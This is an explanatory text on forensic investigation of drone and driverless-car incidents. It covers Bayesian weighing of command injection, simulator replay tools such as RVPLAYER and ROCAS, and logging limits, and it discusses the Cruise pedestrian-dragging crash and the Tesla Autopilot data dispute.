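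An observation can fit one explanation much better than the others and still leave that explanation unlikely. Suppose a drone received a command that the station never logged, and that one stray flight in 100 involves a command injected by an attacker. The odds of injection before anyone reads the logs are then 1 to 99. An unmatched command appears in half of the injection cases, because some attackers work through the operator's own station and leave matching logs. It also appears in one in 100 of the other cases, because apps freeze and people forget about a second tablet. The unmatched command is therefore 50 times likelier under injection, which raises the odds to 50 to 99, or a probability of about one in three.

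Multiplying the odds of 1 to 99 by 50 gives 50 to 99, which raises the probability of injection from 1% to about 34%. Among 10,000 stray flights, 100 involve injection, and 50 of those have an unmatched command, as do 99 of the other 9,900. An innocent explanation is therefore still about twice as likely. An expert who tells a court that the log is "50 times more likely under injection" should expect some listeners to think that injection is 50 times more likely than not.

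If the unmatched command also arrived with a much stronger signal than the pilot's, and that is 20 times likelier under injection, the odds of injection rise to 1,000 to 99, or 91%. But the multiplication is valid only if the strong signal and the missing entry are independent under each explanation. A supervisor standing near the drone with a second authorised tablet, for example, would account for both. The investigator has to rule that out before counting the signal as a separate clue.

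The starting odds are the weakest part of the calculation because nobody has counted how many stray drones received injected commands. If one in ten did, the unmatched command alone would raise the probability of injection to 85%. If one in 1,000 did, the probability would rise to only about 5%. An expert can report how strongly the evidence favours one explanation and show the result for several starting odds. If the conclusion changes across that range, the accurate answer is "We do not know", which Kacianka and colleagues list as a legitimate result.

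### Replay as an experiment

The table compares what different explanations predict. In a replay, the investigator can go further by changing one thing and checking whether the entry still happens. They first run the recorded flight or drive through the software in a simulator without changes, which should reproduce the entry. They then remove a command, correct a setting or take a truck out of the scene, and run the simulation again. If the vehicle now stays out, the factor has passed the but-for test in the simulator.

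If the changed drone turns left instead of right, the simulator cannot just play back the sensor readings recorded on the right-hand path. It has to calculate new ones. That calculation requires the wind speed and direction during the original flight, which most drones do not measure.

#### RVPLAYER

Choi, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *RVPLAYER*, found a way to recover the wind from the flight itself. They first build a model of how the vehicle responds to its motors. The disturbance is then

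*d* = *ṡ* − (F(*s*) + G(*s*)*u*)

where *ṡ* is the measured rate of change of the vehicle's state *s*, and the bracket is the change that the model predicts from that state and the motor commands *u*. If the motors should accelerate a drone north at 2 metres per second squared and it manages only 1.4, the logger stores a push of 0.6 to the south. The replay applies that push again, whatever the motors do in the changed version.

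In one paper's main example, an attacker raises a delivery drone's speed-control gain from 0.6 to 5.7. The drone flies gently for several days without trouble, then crashes when it makes a sharp turn in a strong gust. If the investigator replays the flight without the gain change, the drone doesn't crash. If the investigator instead removes an unrelated settings change, it still does. MAYDAY, a tool that looks for the first controller to go wrong, identified the wrong one because all the controllers looked abnormal within 0.1 seconds of the turn.

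Deleting the gust also prevents the crash, so the gain and the gust both pass the but-for test. Choi and colleagues call the gain the root cause and the gust its trigger. That choice is sensible, but it is based on the expectation that a delivery drone should be able to turn in wind, not on the replay.

When many settings changed during a flight, the program searches for the smallest set of changes that prevents the accident. These changes must also leave the flight before the accident as it was, because otherwise shutting down the drone would count as a solution. Each of the 18 cases of altered settings and strong disturbances took 74 to 178 replays, far too many to fly with a real drone.

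If the unchanged replay does not end where the real vehicle did, a sensor may have given false readings. The program checks the sensors one at a time, starting with those it can compare directly with the known accident site. To find when a false satellite signal began, it compares the satellite track with one calculated from the motion sensors. The gap between the two tracks grows smoothly until the false drift begins, then bends. Taking the gap's rate of change twice turns the bend into a spike of height *c* × *f*, where *c* is the speed of the false drift and *f* is the number of samples per second.

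A drift that starts suddenly at 1.1 metres per second, sampled once a second, produces a spike of 1.1 metres per second squared. If the accelerometer's error is about 0.05 metres per second squared, the spike should stand out as long as the satellite readings are not too noisy. The method could therefore date a slow attack that leaves only small innovations. But an attacker who took a minute to build up to 1.1 metres per second would produce an apparent acceleration of only 0.018 metres per second squared, which is less than the accelerometer's error.

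Choi and colleagues staged 1,194 attacks, 1,146 of them on recorded car journeys. In a comparison on 78 incidents, RVPLAYER found the cause of all 68 attacks and did not report an attack in any of the ten accidents caused by natural disturbances. Its replays followed the original paths with an average error below 0.73 metres.

A smaller experiment is better evidence that the what-if results can be trusted. Three settings changed during a real flight on a square route. The researchers then flew the route again with different subsets of those changes removed, five times for each subset. The replays with the same changes removed stayed close to the real flights. This tested the counterfactuals directly, but only in a light breeze and on a simple route.

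The disturbance left by the subtraction includes everything the model omits, not only wind. If a motor loses thrust, the drone accelerates less than the model predicts, and the logger stores the difference as if it were wind. In a replay without this "wind", the drone would stay out of the zone, and an investigator could blame the weather for a broken motor. Checking the motor commands guards against this error, as in the comparison of a failing motor with a gust.

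#### ACAV and ROCAS

Driverless cars need different tools because they respond to other road users as well as to wind and road friction. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) analyses recordings from Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. It divides a recording into frames of 0.08 seconds and discards the parts unrelated to the accident, which shortened recordings by 62% on average. It then uses rules from California's traffic laws and driver's handbook to mark the dangerous frames, and checks those frames for wrong predictions and plans.

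The program found a causal event in 103 of 110 simulated accidents. The most common type was "vehicle out of control", which it found 103 times. If each type counts once per recording, that label appeared in every accident for which the program found a cause, so it does little to distinguish them. In a stricter test, the researchers put known faults into Apollo and collected 1,206 accident recordings. The program correctly identified the causal events in 96% of accidents triggered by prediction errors and 86% of those triggered by planning errors.

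One of their accidents shows why a causal label still needs a counterfactual test. A car overtook another at a junction because it had mispredicted the path of a third vehicle. When it corrected the prediction, it was travelling at 39 km/h and less than 14 metres away, which the researchers considered too close to yield. Stopping in 14 metres from that speed requires braking at 4.2 metres per second squared, which tyres on a dry road can provide. The report also lists skidding, though, and any delay would have quickly reduced the distance left to stop. Rerunning the scene with good grip would show how much the late prediction contributed.

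*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reruns the scene, changing the surroundings as little as possible until the accident disappears. It compares the messages between the software's modules in the runs with and without the accident to find which module diverged first. It then restores the original surroundings and changes that module's settings.

In one case, an open-source driving system stopped in a roundabout with a red truck ahead. Without the truck, it drove on. The truck looked enough like a red light to raise the software's braking probability to about 0.2, and the software braked at anything above 0.1. Raising that threshold to 0.5 also prevented the stop, but raising the speed limit did not.

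Apollo has 1,114 settings, and a search through all of them found nothing in 12 hours. Narrowing the search to one module left 86% fewer settings to check on average. Feng and colleagues tested the method on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types and found a responsible setting for ten types. The seven accidents of the other two types happened because the software lacked features, such as a way to avoid a vehicle coming from the side.

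Changing a setting may prevent the accident even if that setting was not the one that was wrong. In another case, the system braked for a traffic light that did not apply to it, and the program responded by raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. A car with that setting might also drive through a real red light. The changed settings did better than the originals on 200 further scenes, but those were slight variations of the same accidents. Feng and colleagues say that a person still has to work out why a setting mattered.

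This kind of test, applied to Waymo's May entries in the Bay Area, could replace the filing's "and/or" with a finding for each car. With the invented planner scores for a truck merging beside cones, both failures would be but-for causes.

#### Necessary and sufficient sets

ROCAS cannot trace a failure to a module when a single neural network does all the driving. It can still change the car's surroundings, and newer work concentrates on this. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (October 2026), Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues change only the surroundings, without examining the inside of the software. They distinguish the conditions that reproduce a failure from the changes that prevent it.

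In one example, a simulated car on an obstacle course hits obstacle 6. With all other obstacles removed, either obstacles 3, 5 and 6 or obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 remain, but removing both 1 and 3 does. Similarly, if a parked truck and low sun were each enough to hide a row of cones from a driverless car, the car would still enter the closure in a rerun without the truck, and an investigator might wrongly rule out the truck as a cause.

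Testing every combination of objects quickly becomes impractical, since 20 objects have more than a million subsets. The method therefore uses an approximation that ranks objects by their share of responsibility. It reportedly had a higher success rate and took less computing time than earlier failure-prevention methods that did not use causal reasoning.

This definition of prevention needs care in an investigation because it counts any change that stops the car from failing in the same way. A car that misses obstacle 6 but hits obstacle 4 has "avoided" the failure. At a closed road, a change that kept the car out of the cones but sent it into the side of a truck would also count.

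### How far to trust a replay

#### The simulator can be wrong

The ROCAS accidents themselves happened in a simulator, because companies keep data from real accidents private. The replay was therefore never tested against real conditions, such as traffic cones on a wet night. A replay must at least reproduce the vehicle's entry into the forbidden zone, but a simulator may do so for the wrong reason, especially if somebody adjusted it until it did.

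Vehicles that stayed out provide a better check on the simulator. If 30 cars with the same software passed the same closure that night and three entered, the simulator should keep the other 27 out. If it sends all 30 in, it can't be used to explain what was different about the three. Replay error matters most when a crossing was close. An error of 0.73 metres is unimportant for a drone 228 metres inside a zone, but could change whether the replay puts a car's wheels inside or outside a line of cones.

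#### Other road users would have reacted

Suppose a driverless car travelling at 30 metres per second entered a coned-off lane to avoid a merging truck, and the investigator wants to know what would have happened if it had braked instead. Another car was following 60 metres behind. In the replay, the driverless car brakes at 6 metres per second squared while the follower keeps to its recorded path. The follower hits it after about 4.5 seconds, so entering the closed lane looks like the safer choice.

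A real driver would have braked too. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and the same braking, the follower would have used up 45 of the 60 metres and stopped without a collision. With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, it would have hit the car. The investigator can add a driver model for the follower and try a range of reaction times, but the result then depends on that model.

Companies increasingly use world models, AI systems that generate the video a car's cameras would have recorded had it driven differently. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, note that these models usually start from the moments before the changed action and do not use what the log recorded afterwards. In one test, a red car had pulled out of a side street. When the researchers asked what would have happened if the recording car had accelerated, the model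 produced a plausible video without the red car. This is a serious error for an investigator because the video shows a different situation from the one under investigation.

A proper counterfactual takes three steps: inferring the state of the world from the whole log, changing the action, and working out the result. Zhang and colleagues approximated this by moving the recorded images to the new viewpoint and using the model to fill in only what the cameras had not captured. This recovered much of what the direct predictions had lost. They tested it in a simulator because a real drive cannot be repeated with a different action to record what would have happened.

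They also assume that other road users behave as recorded, which is reasonable for about the first second after the change. A vehicle moving at 30 metres per second travels only 30 metres in that time, which may be enough to test a late swerve between cones, but not a decision to brake 150 metres earlier.

#### The same software can behave differently twice

A driving system's modules run in parallel, so small differences in timing can change its decisions. Feng and colleagues found that two runs with the same setup may differ, so they treat differences in the first few seconds of a comparison as noise and look for a change that clearly exceeds that noise.

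An investigator judging a result needs to allow for identical reruns ending differently. Suppose the unchanged software enters the closure in 60% of its reruns. If the investigator runs the software once as it was and once with a change that has no effect, there is a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) that only the original run enters the closure. Anyone comparing the two videos would probably believe that the change had worked.

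Twenty runs of each version are much more informative. If the original enters the zone in 12 runs and the changed version in 3, a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about once in 250 times if the change had no effect. The 8 original runs that stayed out also belong in the investigator's report, because they show that the recorded conditions made entry likely but not certain.

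## Missing, misleading and withheld records

An investigator can weigh explanations or replay a drive only if the records are good enough. Kacianka and colleagues set four requirements. A log should be sound (the events in it really happened) and complete (it contains every event it was supposed to contain). It should be impossible to alter afterwards and should survive fire and water. Logging should be efficient enough not to interfere with the machine's work. Real recorders fall short on all four, and even a perfect log doesn't help an investigator who cannot get access to it.

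### An accurate record of a wrong decision

A crash that did not involve a forbidden zone best illustrates these limits. At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath.

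Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to look for the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a filing with California's utilities commission, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Exponent's timeline counts from the moment the taxi touched the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
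| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 s | The taxi's software starts to brake and steer |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | A front wheel runs over her, and the anti-lock brakes respond |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again |
| 3.8 s | The traction control responds |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between wheel speeds makes the software order an immediate stop |
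| 8.8 s | The taxi stops for good |

The software chose its response to a collision partly by where on the car the impact was, which it worked out from the tracked position of the object just before contact. At that moment the laser scanners could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The tracked position was therefore wrong, and the software classified a frontal impact as a side impact. It treated this as less severe, so it chose to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

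The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the stored map mislabelled that lane's edge, so the software calculated that the taxi still had to move. Exponent called the side-impact classification the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. By Exponent's account, correcting either error might have kept the taxi where it was, so both may pass the but-for test, and the ranking is partly a judgement about which mattered more.

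The software made a more conspicuous error in the last seconds before contact, when it repeatedly lost its label for the pedestrian. Exponent ruled this out as a cause of the second movement because the software responded to a collision with any unlabelled object exactly as it would to one with a pedestrian.

A log stores what the machine calculated. The "side impact" entry accurately records the software's decision, but the software had misclassified the collision. Similarly, a drone that receives false satellite signals logs the wrong position it calculates from them. The independent evidence of the taxi's collision came from its left side camera, which showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop.

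### Events that nobody planned to record

Completeness is harder to achieve because designers can only plan to log events they expect. Kacianka and colleagues note that developers usually choose log entries for their own needs. In their example, a cleaning robot in a room with a vase logs each time its bumper touches something. It hits a wall about every 30 seconds when crossing the room and every 5 seconds when turning. A collision after 15 seconds suggests it hit something else, but that could have been the vase or a cat that then knocked the vase over. The researchers propose letting owners add new entries, such as how hard the bumper pressed, without waiting for an update to the robot's main software.

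The Cruise taxi had no log entry for a person under the car. Exponent found traces of her in records kept for other purposes, including those of the anti-lock brakes, traction control and wheel speeds. According to the blogger Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the software attributed the difference in wheel speeds to a failed sensor and stopped the taxi for that reason, without detecting that it was dragging anyone. Otherwise the taxi could have driven up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop.

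A sudden loss of power can also leave a gap. A flight controller usually collects log entries in memory and writes them to its card in blocks. Suppose it produces 15 kilobytes of log data a second and holds up to 30 kilobytes in memory. If a crash tears out the battery, the log can lose its last two seconds, in which a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 30 metres.

Overwriting can destroy a complete record. Suppose a robotaxi company deletes its full logs after 30 days, and a road agency finds the car on traffic camera footage after six weeks. The company may still have the route and times, but not the images and object lists that would explain why the car entered the closure. A collision usually protects the data, as it did at Cruise, where the system automatically gave the video high priority. A car that drives through a closed road without a collision doesn't trigger this protection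 and leaves no record in its EDR.

### The cost of keeping everything

An operator could close many of these gaps by saving everything, but this conflicts with the efficiency requirement. A camera with 2 million pixels, 3 bytes per pixel and 30 frames a second produces

2,000,000 × 3 × 30 = 180 megabytes a second.

Uncompressed video from one camera would take up about 15.6 terabytes a day. Compression might reduce this to 1 megabyte a second, or 86 gigabytes a day, but the images would lose some of the detail that the driving software used. Nine compressed streams from each of 3,000 cars would still total 2.3 petabytes a day.

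A list of 200 detected objects at 50 bytes each, saved ten times a second, takes up only 8.6 gigabytes a day. But an operator that keeps only these lists and discards the images may be unable to tell when the lists are wrong. In the Cruise crash, the object data were wrong and the images showed why.

Limited capacity also affected what Cruise's staff knew in the first hours. The taxi first sent a three-second, low-resolution clip, then a better 14-second clip that ended before the second movement. Sending short clips first was a sensible way to get pictures quickly over a mobile link, but the complete 45-second video from nine cameras was not available until the taxi was back at a Cruise facility. It was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system did not notify anyone until 6:28, when it had processed the rest of the car's data.

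### How regulators got an incomplete account

Other records exposed the dragging before most employees could watch the full video. A contractor at the scene had taken more than 100 photos and videos, some showing a trail of blood along the taxi's path, and these were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. At 3:45 a.m., a Cruise director who had checked the data sent to the remote assistance centre told colleagues that the taxi had moved another one or two car lengths after stopping. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees had been told of the dragging before Cruise met regulators later that morning.

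By then Cruise had already issued a press statement that described the Nissan's role but left out the taxi's second movement, which the staff who wrote the statement did not yet know about. After senior managers learned of the movement, they decided not to correct the statement. Staff continued to tell reporters that the taxi had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian.

Cruise planned to play the full video for the regulators and answer their questions. Notes from a preparatory meeting describe the second movement as the "Biggest issue candidly", and the team had an answer ready in case NHTSA asked about it. But the employee who played the video was at home with a poor internet connection, and the picture froze or went blank. Nobody from Cruise then described what the regulators had missed.

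A later meeting that afternoon shows how much the connection mattered. The video played properly for San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments. According to Luu, an official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, and a discussion followed.

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. Its written report, filed an hour later, did not mention the dragging, although the form required a description of events before, during and after the crash. The paralegal who wrote it said he didn't know about the car's second movement. When the next report was due on October 10, he asked colleagues for updates, particularly on the pedestrian's condition. One replied that there was no news, meaning only about her condition, and the paralegal reported that nothing had changed. After GM urged Cruise to be more thorough, the third report included the dragging.

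California's DMV received the full video on October 13 and suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24. The DMV said Cruise had shown it only part of the crash in a briefing, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise employees recalled playing the whole video, but an internal forensic review could not establish which version they had shown.

#### Mistake or concealment

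Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. Cruise accepted these conclusions, and nine people left the company in December 2023 because of its response to the crash.

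In November 2024, Cruise admitted to a US Justice Department charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, says that Cruise did not correct the report even after sending NHTSA the video. Cruise made the admission in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors do not pursue the charge if the company meets the terms, so it had reasons to sign besides guilt.

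At least some Cruise staff realised that regulators had an incomplete picture of the dragging and left it that way. According to Luu, a company lawyer wrote after the DMV meeting that no regulator had "really clued in" to the second movement, and another employee called it lucky that the DMV had not asked. The evidence therefore does not support a simple technical mishap, but it does not support a plan to hide the dragging from regulators either, because Cruise would hardly have sent NHTSA the full video within hours if it had had such a plan.

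Quinn Emanuel's account also has limits. The firm did not interview the regulators, and several contractors whom Cruise had laid off declined to talk or did not reply. One of them, a remote assistance operator, had reportedly told Cruise of seeing and hearing bumps. The legal scholar Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM, and that the firm's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions.

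### The data Tesla said it did not have

Cruise's complete video survived and reached a regulator the next day, but in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs' lawyers went years without the equivalent record. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. McGee had dropped his phone and was bending down to look for it when the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

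Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, report that Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have electronic data that would show how the crash unfolded. The plaintiffs had recovered a chip from the car, and their lawyers asked greentheonly, a hacker experienced with damaged Teslas, to decode it. According to the journalists' account, quoted in FlowingData (2025), the hacker connected a flash drive with a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's storage at a Starbucks near Miami airport and within minutes found the data, which the car had marked for deletion.

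On most storage, marking a file for deletion only frees the space it occupies. The contents stay until new data overwrite them, which is another reason not to start up a machine that may hold evidence. The recovered files also confirmed that Tesla had received the data from the car right after the crash. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

The data showed that Autopilot had detected the pedestrians before the collision, according to the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua. The plaintiffs used the data to reconstruct what the car's software had registered and at what distances. Tesla's lawyer admitted that the company had been "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything. Even if Tesla hid nothing, the plaintiffs got the record only because they had the chip and somebody outside Tesla who could read it. If the car had been scrapped, they would have had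 to rely on Tesla to search its own servers.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

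Tesla's appeal is pending in the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Several groups, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), filed briefs supporting Tesla on July 9, 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to the size of the punitive award and to a legal duty to fit safety features that are not standard. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the total from about $243 million to $170 million. None of these arguments is about the missing data, so the appeal may not affect that dispute.

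### Who may read the log

The company that built the machine usually decides who can read its log. Fortune (2018) reported that after a Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in California, the data in the car were in a format that only Tesla could read. Federal investigators also needed Tesla's cooperation to get the data the car had sent to the company's servers. DJI now has similar control over many of its drones' logs because they are encrypted.

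Police can often legally seize a vehicle, but they need to know what data it contains. After the San Francisco crash, officers let Cruise take the taxi back to its facility instead of impounding it. In exchange, they received a copy of the 14-second video, which ended before the dragging. It was probably the longest clip anyone could watch at that point, but the exchange left Cruise as the only one with the complete record for the rest of the night.

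Even an outside expert may depend on the company. Exponent inspected the taxi and spent several days going through its data frame by frame. But Cruise supplied the documents, data and software that Exponent used, and the firm stated that it could not guarantee they were accurate or complete.

#### Trade secrets

Companies reasonably argue that full logs would reveal how their systems work. A competitor could learn the range at which a car detects a pedestrian, and an attacker could learn which inputs make it brake. Cruise said the redactions in Exponent's report protected confidential business information.

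Smith objects that Cruise redacted far too much of Exponent's report. Cruise blacked out the number of outside views the car's cameras could capture, and Smith asks what it could gain by hiding that. More seriously, whole pages of the chapters on the impact and the second movement are blank, so readers get Exponent's conclusion about the side impact without most of the evidence for it.

A court can order a company to show its logs in confidence to the other side's experts, and a regulator can examine them on similar terms. Trade secrecy is therefore a reason to limit who sees the data, but not to let only the company see them.

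#### Privacy

A driverless car films everyone it passes, and its records can show where passengers live or how badly somebody was hurt. The contractor who photographed the Cruise scene was told to bring in his phone instead of posting the pictures to the usual chat channel, and he believed this was to protect the woman's privacy.

Protecting a victim's privacy can also serve a company's interests. Cruise's chief executive at the time, Kyle Vogt, reportedly wanted to show the media only four seconds of video, to spare people from seeing the victim's injuries. That clip showed the Nissan's impact but nothing that the taxi did. His concern may have been sincere, but someone without a stake in the case should decide what to cut. Investigators can watch the original in confidence, and the public version can blur the victim while still showing how the car moved.

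### The ethical black box and rules on access

Most proposals would either make the machine record more or take control of the record away from its maker. The best-known proposal of the first kind is *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), in which the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously save sensor data, the machine's actions and the relevant internal state of its software, including its decisions. "Ethical" refers to the duty to be able to explain an accident to those it harmed, and the box does not evaluate the robot's behavior.

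An ethical black box would help most with machines that now record only their movements. An EDR can show that a car braked, while an ethical black box could also show that the software had classified an impact as a side impact and chosen to pull over. Decisions take up little space, so storage is a weak objection. A harder problem is that a neural network may not produce a reason that the box could save.

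Cruise already had most of this information in its own logs. A black box of the same design would have added little on October 3, because the complete record existed before the first briefing and the failure was in what people did with it. The regulator had no independent way to get that record. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a senior safety officer or engineer and a regulatory lawyer approve every crash report, and that Cruise promptly correct earlier ones. These steps are sensible, but the company would still be describing its own accidents.

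An access rule could instead require operators to deposit the raw record with a neutral body within hours of an incident, with a hash to expose later changes. At 1 megabyte a second per camera, 45 seconds from nine cameras is about 400 megabytes, which is easy to store. NHTSA noticed the dragging from the video, not from Cruise's report, which suggests that such a rule would have worked. The DMV would have had the full video ten days sooner. In the Tesla case, a deposited copy would have settled in 2019 whether the data existed.

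Entries into forbidden zones that involve no collision would need a different trigger. Operators could save each car's position once a second, which at 50 bytes an entry takes about 4 megabytes a day. The neutral body could compare these tracks with the road agency's list of closures and demand the full log wherever they overlap. That would catch a car that had classified a closed ramp as open, if the list was up to date and the car's calculated position was right.
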